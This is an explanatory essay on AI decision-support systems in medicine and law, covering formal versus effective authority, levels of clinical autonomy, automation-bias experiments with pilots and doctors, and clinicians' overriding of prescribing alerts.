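# Designing AI systems that leave the final judgment to human professionals

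## What does it mean for an AI system to leave the decision to a professional?

Doctors, judges and caseworkers now make many of their decisions with advice from an AI system. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) lists patients' medical risks, pretrial release and child abuse among the subjects of such advice. In all these settings, a person has the formal right to decide. An *adjunct system* is an AI system meant to inform a professional's decision, not to make it.

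Suppose a man comes to an emergency department after vomiting blood. An AI system reads his record, estimates that his risk of a serious bleed is low, and recommends discharge. The doctor examines him briefly, sees the recommendation and signs. Similar systems exist. *Evaluating an AI Decision Support System for the Emergency Department* (Van Der Haas, Roskamp and colleagues, 2026) uses past patients' data to test a model that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to a hospital ward, and examines how much time the model might take off the admission decision. In the man's case, the doctor signed the discharge. But if she would have signed an admission just as readily had the system recommended one, it is unclear whether she made the decision.

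### Formal authority and effective influence

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) model the same problem inside firms in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she refrains when the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants. The superior has probability *E* of learning how good the options are, and the subordinate has probability *e*. If the superior learns this, she chooses for herself. Otherwise, she does best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, since a blind choice of her own might be worse. The subordinate therefore controls the outcome in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases, despite having no formal authority.

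The same model can be applied roughly to a doctor as the superior and an AI system as the subordinate. In an invented example, the system has an informed answer for 80% of patients and the doctor works out her own view of 90%, so the system settles 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of cases. If a crowded night cuts the doctor's share to 30%, the system settles 56%, even though the rules haven't changed. Real doctors are rarely wholly informed or wholly ignorant, and a risk model has no preferences of its own, only a training target that may fit a particular patient badly. Still, the example shows why rubber-stamping can be the sensible choice for a doctor who has no time to look, which people who complain about inattentive doctors overlook.

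Both habit and institutions can lead professionals to defer to a system. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that people may begin to defer to a system that keeps performing well, until it has an informal authority that nobody assigned to it. In the interviews with workers for *From Tool to Agent* (2026), some recommendation systems worked as assistants because judging and overriding their output was a normal part of the job, while others worked as managers because the organization expected staff to follow the output and justify any departure from it. The same discharge recommendation could work either way, depending on whether the doctor must fill in a form to disagree.

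The *effective decision-maker* is whoever's output settles the outcome in practice, whatever the formal assignment of authority. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) holds that a person's approval has substance only if that person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and really override or escalate. Those conditions establish what the doctor is able to do. Whether she does it is a matter of behavior, and there is a simple test for it. Hold the case fixed, change only the recommendation, and see how far the decision moves:

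influence = P(discharge, given advice to discharge) − P(discharge, given advice to admit)

Both probabilities concern the same patient with the same findings. A value of 0 means the doctor effectively makes the decision, and a value of 1 means the system does. The test identifies who decides but doesn't measure whether they decide well. The system's influence is not a fault in itself, since a doctor should follow good advice.

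It also differs from counting how often doctor and system agree. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 consultations with simulated patients. A diagnostic assistant ran in all of them, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only about half. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). Doctors who could not see it did so in 19 of 47 (40.4%). So most of the agreement would have happened anyway, presumably because the cases that mislead a machine also mislead people. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 36.8, too wide to rule out no influence at all. (The assistant's manufacturer is among the authors' affiliations.)

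It is just as important to compare decisions with and without AI on the same cases. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* (2026) describes a hospital that showed doctors an AI reading of heart tracings on alternating days. Doctors discharged 26.3% of patients without it and 39.2% with it. But the patients also differed, with average levels of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, of 10,373 in one group and 17,035 in the other, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap came from the AI.

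Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive-care doctors the same written cases, with an AI system's suggested dose on some trials and without it on others. The suggestion shifted the fluid prescription by an average of 90 milliliters an hour. How useful the doctors said they found the AI's explanations was unrelated to how closely they followed its doses.

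How much an AI system influences professionals also depends on how its output is worded. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians to read summaries of mental-health crisis calls and send either medical help or the police. Some saw the output of a model that the researchers had biased against Black and Muslim men. Explicit recommendations from this model to call the police multiplied the clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.8, while flags from the same model for a risk of violence had no detectable effect. Flags from an unbiased model did influence clinicians somewhat, so advice can still affect decisions when it is worded less directly.

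*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analyzes a randomized trial in which giving a judge a pretrial risk score changed the judge's decisions little overall, and Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, finds at most modest effects across the research on pretrial and sentencing decisions. These results suggest that judges are still making the decisions. But the trial compared having a score with having none, which is a weaker test of influence than reversing the advice. A judge who already leans the way the score points will not change the decision after seeing it, even if the opposite score would have changed it.

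### Two designs that share a name

People use "defer" for two different system designs. An adjunct system never issues the final decision, so in medicine the doctor decides about every patient. Other systems decide some cases themselves and refer the rest to a person. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine et al., 2024) cites research on both algorithms that pass certain cases to a human and people who are free to override an algorithm's recommendation.

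*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) argues for splitting the caseload between the AI system and clinicians. At present, AI is used as an adjunct, which means clinicians keep all the authority and see the AI's output either from the start or after their own first review. The man in the emergency department therefore always gets a doctor's decision, whereas with a split caseload he would get one only if the system passed his case on. If the system kept his case, it would make the decision alone.

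*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* explores a system that learns which cases benefit from advice and stays silent on the others, while the person decides all of them. A doctor using such a system sees no advice when it is silent, but she makes the decision either way. In a split caseload, where the system decides some cases itself, its silence means that she decides instead of the system.

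### Degrees of autonomy

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a five-level gradient for clinical AI. At A0, informational support, the system might show the doctor a patient's test results and the relevant guideline. At A1, advisory decision support, it recommends discharge. At A2, human-confirmed execution, it also prepares the discharge order and prescriptions, which go out once the doctor authorizes them. At A3, bounded delegated action, it discharges patients within set limits without anyone approving each discharge. At A4, adaptive autonomous management, it manages a patient's care over time and adjusts the plan as results come in.

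Gradings like this come from the levels-of-automation scales of human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978 for the remote control of undersea vehicles. It has ten steps, ranging from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it all.

Two boundaries on the gradient matter most. Between A1 and A2, the system starts to prepare actions that are ready to carry out. A doctor who receives only a recommendation still has to write the order and may reconsider while writing it. If the system has already drafted the order, the doctor can agree with one click but has to do more work to disagree. Liu and Liu therefore require explicit, informed authorization for the particular case before anything is released. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) similarly treats drafting orders for approval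 and placing them as different levels of agency, and calls for human oversight before an irreversible action, not as a nominal final review.

That case-by-case authorization disappears between A2 and A3. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) also places the critical step between advice and delegated execution. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose the man's discharge takes effect in ten minutes unless the doctor objects. She is present and can stop it, but she has not authorized it, so by Liu and Liu's criterion it is delegated action. A Utah draft law from November 2026 also does not count such an arrangement as meaningful review, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

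Most health-care AI still leaves the decision to a professional. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) report that even systems sold as autonomous agents operate under near-total human oversight because of safety, regulation and liability.

Liu and Liu's gradient assigns a level according to who may execute the action and whether a person authorizes each case. They also record the system's influence on the decision, but that influence does not determine the level. A discharge recommender can therefore be at A1, with every formal safeguard in place, and still determine nearly every outcome. Each level applies to one task and one action in one workflow, so the same software may be at A1 for discharges and A3 for appointment reminders. Liu and Liu leave it to future evaluation to establish whether independent assessors would assign the same system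 the same level.

### The vocabulary of reliance

The terms for interactions between professionals and AI systems are similar enough to be confused, and writers in the field do not always distinguish them.

| Term | Meaning | In the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Acting on a system's advice; a behavior, unlike trust, which is an attitude | The doctor discharges the man because the system recommended it |
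| Over-reliance | Following advice that is wrong | He is still bleeding, and she sends him home as advised |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting advice that is right | He is fit to leave, and she admits him anyway |
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept automated output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence | She sees the low risk estimate and does not ask whether he takes blood thinners |
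| Override | A professional's decision against a system's recommendation or alert | She dislikes his pallor and admits him against the advice |
| Abstention | A model's withholding of an answer on a particular case | His blood count is missing, and the system gives no recommendation |
| Deferral | The routing of a particular case to a person, who then decides it | The system clears other patients itself but sends this man's case to her |

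A doctor over-relies on an AI system when she follows advice that is wrong. Automation bias depends instead on how she reached her decision, so a doctor who considers only the system's advice is biased even when that advice is right. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that the bias is strongest under time pressure and heavy workload, which are the conditions that lead hospitals to buy such tools.

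### Why keep a person in charge

Judged only on predictive accuracy, AI systems often outperform professionals. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (2026) covers five studies of emergency admission and similar outcomes. The models had AUCs between 0.80 and 0.93. The AUC here is the chance that a model ranks a patient who is admitted above one who is not. Conventional triage or clinicians scored between 0.72 and 0.80 in the studies that included them.

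Yet a doctor may know things that the model cannot. Alur and colleagues studied 2,893 patients much like the man in the example, who came to an emergency department with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score for such patients uses nine inputs. The researchers sorted the patients into 669 groups whose members were identical on all nine, so no algorithm using only those inputs could tell them apart. Within the groups, the doctors' choices to admit or discharge still carried information about who would come to harm, so the doctors were evidently drawing on something outside the score. Because most groups held only a handful of patients, the analysis shows that doctors add information on average, but not for which patients they do so. Sometimes the person is simply more accurate. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) found that replacing a judge with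 a pretrial risk score made cash-bail decisions worse.

Accountability is another reason, and it involves more than having someone to blame. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) separates three questions: who is to blame, who can justify the decision, and whose decision it was. On this view, a decision belongs to a person when it reflects that person's value judgments. A recommendation to discharge a patient includes a value judgment about how low the risk must be to send them home. A doctor who signs off without knowing that threshold may still take the blame, but she has not made that judgment herself.

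Leaving the decision to a professional can also make economic sense. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans model an organization that needs its staff to keep finding things out. Because staff have less incentive to do so when they expect a machine to decide, the organization has reason to leave them the decision, and even to invest less in the AI's reliability.

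Finally, a professional may catch the system's errors. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear disease from images and then saw an AI system's answer, which differed from theirs in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to the system's answer 395 times, including 16 times when it was wrong, which is over-reliance. They rejected it 104 times. In 33 of those cases they caught a system error and their final diagnosis was right, and in the other 71 their final diagnosis was wrong.

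## How readily do professionals adopt a machine's mistakes?

A doctor can catch a system's error only if she checks its output against something else. In the 1990s, as airlines automated more cockpit work, psychologists began using flight simulators to measure how often people skip that check. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named this tendency automation bias in 1996, and their research group studied two kinds of error that result from it.

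A *commission error* means following a wrong prompt, as when the doctor sends a bleeding man home on a system's advice. An *omission error* means missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a nurse who is counting on an alarm that never sounds overlooks the man's falling blood pressure on the screen.

### The cockpit experiments

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had pilots of computerized aircraft fly simulated routes that contained chances for both errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes one such case, on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down based on the message.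 Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that tested whether people would miss the same problems without an automated aid. In it, 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centered while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever one of these called for it. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, and the other half served as a comparison group. The researchers told the students with the aid that the map and gauges were always accurate but the aid was not. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

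Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it missed, while students without it overlooked 0.18 (3%) of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The 65% figure has no baseline, since students without the aid received no wrong instructions.

Students with the aid still did better overall because it was usually right. They responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82% on average when it was 94%, so overrating the aid doesn't explain why they followed it.

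*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder had pilots deal with in-flight icing, either unaided or with one of two aids. One aid identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do. Both improved the pilots' decisions when the aids were right, but when the aids were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's behavior that something didn't fit. Their performance suffered more when the wrong aid also recommended an action.

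### Experiments on doctors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms for suspicion of cancer alongside a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was deliberately wrong on 12 of 40 test images. The least experienced radiologists were right on about 80% of images when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. Nobody rated the images without a suggestion, so the drop reflects both how much right suggestions helped and how much wrong ones hurt.

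In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors who know about these systems do better. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. For every case, the doctors could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, ignore it or use conventional references. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

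Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

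These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation on someone who reads it. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and the scores appear to cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the flawed recommendations did no harm on those three, the loss on the others would be nearer 28 points. The age of the model, ChatGPT-4o, matters little here because the researchers planted the errors themselves. A better model would make such errors less often but would not necessarily make doctors better at spotting them.

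The course evidently didn't make the doctors immune, although the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Skitka had found some benefit from narrower training in a second experiment, with 144 students. Students who were taught specifically about commission and omission errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. The lesson made no difference to omission errors. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not reliably reduce either kind of error.

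Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured the bias in pathology using mistakes made by a real model. Their 28 participants were nearly all pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of cells in a tissue image that were tumor cells, which laboratories need to know because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumor cells can miss a mutation. Each participant judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with the model's estimate on the screen. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

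The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one common test. Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 38 went from right to wrong in line with a wrong prediction, which is the 7% automation bias rate they report. Another 29 went from wrong to right in line with a correct prediction. Although harmful switches across the threshold outnumbered helpful ones, the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentage on average when they had the model.

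The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including many where the error was impossible because the model was right or the expert had been wrong to begin with. The rate among cases where the error was possible must be higher. On the other hand, some of the 38 might have crossed the threshold without AI, because pathologists' estimates of tumor content are known to vary a lot. The experiment had no second round without AI to check this. Rosbach and colleagues note that an earlier review found comparable rates of 6% to 11% in other medical specialties.

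In these experiments the doctors never learned whether the advice had been good. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments that gave doctors this information. The 223 physicians treated imaginary patients with an invented disease and read that an AI system had classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to a new drug. For each of 60 patients, they chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

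In the first experiment (105 doctors), 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors treated 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug on a scale from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the right answer was 50 for both. Many patients therefore went without a drug that would have helped them.

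Those doctors had some excuse, because the evidence they saw contradicted the label only weakly. On average they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little to compare the treated ones with. Comparing recoveries across the two labels would have meant comparing roughly 27 treated patients with 17, and in samples that small a gap of 14 points could easily arise by chance.

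The doctors' error is harder to excuse in the second experiment, in which 118 doctors judged a drug that did nothing. Seventy percent of patients recovered with or without it, and the doctors left about 25 of the 60 untreated, so they could make a fair comparison. They still rated the drug 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others. Most of that error is not specific to AI, since people often credit a useless treatment when patients tend to recover anyway. The classification accounts for the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings.

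### Is the bias specific to machines?

In a reply to the Qazi trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that its result shows the general effect of wrong information on diagnosis, not a bias specific to machines. A wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may mislead a doctor too. The trial compared good and bad advice from the same chatbot, so it cannot rule out this explanation.

A further arm would separate the two explanations. Some doctors would receive the same recommendations, word for word, as the opinion of a human colleague. The part of the harm that belongs to the machine is then a difference between two differences:

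machine-specific harm = (score with right advice − score with wrong advice, from a machine) − (score with right advice − score with wrong advice, from a colleague)

If a colleague's wrong opinion also produced a 14-point gap, none of the harm would be specific to machines. A group with no advice would also show how much of the gap arose because wrong recommendations hurt some doctors and how much because right ones helped the others.

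*Do as AI Say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared how physicians respond to advice labelled as coming from an AI system or from a human expert. The researchers showed chest X-rays and diagnostic advice to 265 physicians, about half of them radiologists. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers presented some of it as AI output. Wrong advice made the physicians less accurate under either label. The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they believed it came from AI.

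| Experiment | What the researchers compared wrong AI advice with | Same advice from a human source? |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Right suggestions from the same supposed system | No |
| Qazi and colleagues | Error-free recommendations from the same chatbot | No |
| Rosbach and colleagues | The same experts' estimates without AI | No |
| Vinas and colleagues | The opposite label from the same classifier | No |
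| Gaube and colleagues | Right advice, and the same advice under a radiologist's label | Yes |

Two other results support the same conclusion. Vinas and colleagues had earlier run their experiments on lay internet users without explicitly saying that an AI had made the classification, and they found the same pattern. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine a flight in which the computer indicated a problem with one engine and the gauges indicated a problem with the other. She told them how reliable each source was and varied those figures over 18 choices. The students followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer.

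The best evidence on the other side also comes from aviation. Aviation Today reports a study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with paper checklists. But the crews with paper checklists had to look for a diagnosis themselves, so the two groups differed in how much they had to investigate as well as in whether they had a machine.

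The objection looks right about the label, since doctors do not seem to believe wrong advice more readily when it is attributed to a machine. The harm is no smaller for that, and a machine can cause it on a scale that no colleague can, by giving the same wrong answer to every doctor who uses it. The objection matters more for the choice of remedy. If the trouble came from faith in computers, hospitals could warn staff that computers err. If it comes from having any ready-made answer, a warning about AI would not address the cause, and the system would have to get doctors to look at the evidence for themselves.

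### Why people accept wrong advice

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort and a ready answer makes it seem unnecessary. To test this, Manzey and colleagues used a simulated life-support system that hid each reading until the operator clicked on it, so they could see who had checked a diagnosis before accepting it. In two earlier studies with such a simulation, 21% of participants in one and 75% in the other followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong. Most of them had not looked at all the readings needed to check it. Only a minority of the people who had looked at them all made the mistake.

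Skitka's imaginary flight fits this account, because the students in that scenario had both sources in front of them and chose sensibly. But incomplete checking does not explain every error. Manzey and colleagues also found operators who saw the contradicting information and discounted it, and others who called up the right reading without taking it in. People also do not necessarily feel that they are saving effort. Skitka's students reported that the task was just as hard with the aid as without it, and that they tried just as hard.

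Anchoring is a second candidate. It means that a number or idea a person has already met pulls the later judgment toward itself. For numerical estimates, researchers measure the pull as the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − own first estimate) / (advice − own first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, then sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight on the prediction is 10/20, or 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the prediction and 1 if she adopts it. In a statistical model of all 560 estimates, Rosbach and colleagues found a weight of 0.44 on the AI's prediction and 0.55 on the expert's own earlier estimate. People typically move only about 30% of the way toward advice.

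A weight near one half can be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is good practice. But the experts also moved toward the prediction, though less far, when it was less accurate than their own first estimate, which is worrying. Experts who can't tell which predictions are bad will do this. The 0.44 may also be somewhat too high as a measure of the AI's influence, because an expert who ignored the AI but took a careful second look would tend to move toward the true percentage, and therefore toward a decent prediction.

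Evidence on when people see the advice bears more directly on anchoring. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. The advice was available in both orders, so effort alone doesn't easily explain the difference. Seeing the answer first may still discourage people from working one out, so the two mechanisms can operate together.

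The third explanation is that people feel less responsible when they share a task with a machine, much as they try less hard when they share it with other people. In Skitka's first experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and commission (0.66). But they answered after the task, and someone who had relied on the aid for an hour might well describe it that way whatever their reason for relying on it.

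Attempts to change responsibility directly have had little effect. In the experiment with 144 students, working in pairs neither raised nor lowered the number of errors, though the benefit of a second observer might have offset the effect of sharing responsibility. Mosier and colleagues found no significant difference when they made pilots accountable for their performance. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord did check more, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Of the three explanations, diffused responsibility has the weakest support, which counts somewhat against the common idea that naming a human decision-maker is enough to make that person vigilant.

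### Experience and time pressure

Experience seems to reduce reliance on AI but not eliminate it. Rosbach and colleagues asked their experts to choose one of four experience bands, from under five years to over 15. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each band, so the most senior group would score about 0.18 below the most junior, though only two participants were in the junior band. Experts who had been more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less.

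The very experienced radiologists in the mammography study still did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. The doctors in the Vinas experiments had practiced for more than ten years on average and behaved much like the earlier lay participants, but they were judging an invented disease, so they had little relevant experience. Knowing a field helps when it gives the professional an independent way to reach the answer. A doctor who relies less on a system because of long experience will also reject more of its good advice.

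Users' experience with the system also matters. In the life-support studies, participants who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them. Manzey and colleagues found that a failure changes people's behavior more than a run of correct advice does. This is a problem for very reliable systems, whose users may work for months without seeing the kind of error they are supposed to catch.

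The evidence on time pressure is less settled than warnings about busy clinics suggest. Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Right estimates turned wrong in 19 of 280 cases both with and without the countdown. The mistakes were larger with it, missing the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes the bias more severe but not more frequent.

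However, a gap of that size could well be chance, since there were 19 mistakes on each side and results varied widely within both groups. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts it at about 1.3 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of two. The finding about reliance is firmer. Across all the estimates, reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, a statistically significant difference. Some earlier experiments outside medicine found more reliance under time pressure, while others found less. A countdown is also unlike the pressure of a pathologist's day, which comes from the specimens still waiting.

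### What written cases leave out

Nearly all the medical evidence here comes from experiments in which doctors judged cases on a screen and no patient could be harmed. These experiments can show that wrong advice changes doctors' answers, because the researchers control who sees it. They are a poor guide to how often this happens on a ward, and their estimates could be too high or too low.

A doctor at a bedside can learn more than the participants in these studies could. She can examine the patient, repeat a test, ask a colleague or wait an hour, and any of these may reveal a bad recommendation. Vinas and colleagues deliberately withheld information about medical history and other illnesses, and they accept that following a classifier may be reasonable for a doctor who knows nothing else about a disease. Rosbach and colleagues note that their experts had no clinical background information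 and may have taken less care than they would with a real patient.

Other features of practice could make matters worse. Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of the recommendations that one group saw, often enough that an alert doctor might become suspicious. A system in routine use may be wrong on one case in fifty. AHRQ calls the likely response automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a highly reliable system less closely. This takes long exposure to develop, so an experiment with six cases can't reproduce it.

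The overall harm from this bias also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose doctors follow 60% of a system's wrong recommendations. If half of its recommendations are wrong, they will adopt a mistake in 30% of cases. If 2% are wrong, they will do so in 1.2% of cases, and the system may prevent many more errors than that. The vignettes help estimate how often doctors follow wrong advice. The system's error rate has to come from the hospital using it, since the rate will differ between hospitals and change over time.

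Vignette studies are weakest at measuring omission errors. Each case comes with a recommendation, so the doctor already knows that it needs her attention. But when a system monitors a whole ward and flags a handful of patients, she has to notice the ones it missed without being prompted.

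## Why do clinicians dismiss most of the alerts they see?

The doctors in those experiments accepted wrong advice too readily. At work, though, doctors reject most prescribing alerts, which are one of the most common kinds of computer advice. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than machine learning, but hospitals have used them for decades, so they provide a long record of what happens when software interrupts a professional who makes the final decision.

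### From rule to override

Suppose a doctor prescribes ibuprofen for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The prescribing software compares the new order with the patient's recorded drugs and allergies, using rules that include a list of interacting drug pairs, often graded by severity. Ibuprofen and warfarin are on the list because together they raise the risk of bleeding. An alert pops up, and the doctor has to respond before she can continue. She can cancel the order or, in some systems, switch to a lower dose or another drug with one click. She can also override the alert, but many systems then require her to select or type a reason.

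Some systems use a *hard stop*, which blocks the order or makes the alert very slow to override. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) mentions cases in which hard stops kept patients from getting potentially life-saving treatment in time. These cases are a good argument for letting doctors override most alerts.

The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts are not very informative. "Will monitor" is among the most common, and it is often untrue. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), cited by Hussain and colleagues, found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where the prescriber had chosen that kind of reason.

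Counting clicks can also understate how often doctors follow alerts, since a doctor may dismiss the pop-up and lower the dose an hour later. In three studies reviewed by Hussain and colleagues, acceptance rates were 26%, 40% and 18% when researchers counted only clicks in the pop-up, and 41%, 66% and 47% when they also counted later changes in the patient's chart. The second method can overstate the alert's effect, because it includes changes the doctor would have made anyway. An override rate is therefore a poor measure of whether doctors are making the decisions themselves.

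### How many overrides are mistakes?

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts in the pooled data, and between 55.4% and 95.7% in individual studies. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, too wide a range for an average to mean much.

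*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices whose software had screened out many unimportant warnings. Prescribers there accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts, about twice the share in the pooled data. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and judged 68.2% of these overrides appropriate. The rest put patients at risk of problems such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

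In older outpatient records covering all types of medication alerts, prescribers overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of 600 overrides appropriate. Prescribers overrode kidney-function and allergy warnings at almost the same rate (78.0% and 77.4%), but the reviewers found only 12% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides. The override rates alone would have made the two kinds of alert look equally useful.

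### The arithmetic of rare harm

When harmful orders are rare, even a fairly accurate system produces mostly false alerts. Take an invented hospital where 1% of 10,000 orders are harmful. Its alert system has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the harmful orders, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it stays silent on 90% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful orders. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 harmless orders, which adds 990 false alerts. The share of alerts that are right is

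(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099) ≈ 8.3%

where prevalence is the share of orders that are harmful. A doctor who judged every alert perfectly would override 990 of 1,080, or 92%.

| Alert system | Right alerts | False alerts | Harmful orders missed | Alerts a perfect doctor would override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
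| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 90% | 90 | 990 | 10 | 92% |
| Sensitivity 99%, specificity 90% | 99 | 990 | 1 | 91% |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 99% | 90 | 99 | 10 | 52% |
| Sensitivity 60%, specificity 99% | 60 | 99 | 40 | 62% |

How often the doctor should override alerts depends heavily on their specificity and barely on their sensitivity. A hospital that only raises the alert threshold will probably get results like those in the last row, with far fewer false alerts but four times as many harmful orders missed.

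None of this excuses a doctor who overrides alerts without reading them. Suppose a second doctor has learned that about one alert in twelve matters, so she responds to one in twelve, roughly at random. Psychologists call this probability matching. Like the perfect doctor, she overrides 92% of alerts, but she lets through about 83 of the 90 harmful orders the system flagged, while the perfect doctor lets through none.

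### Overload or desensitization?

*Alert fatigue* is a decline in appropriate responses to alerts, attributed to their number, repetition or irrelevance. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes. With *overload*, a clinician gets more information than she has the time or attention to sort, so she misses the alerts that matter. With *desensitization*, she responds less and less to a particular alert because she has seen it so often. Hospitals should cut uninformative alerts if the cause is overload, but they might do better to retire old alerts or change how they look if it's desensitization.

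The researchers tested both ideas on three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and about 326,000 drug interaction and allergy alerts. If overload explained the dismissals, acceptance should have been lower among clinicians who had more patients, sicker patients, more alerts per visit or more repeated alerts, meaning alerts the same clinician had already received about the same patient within a year.

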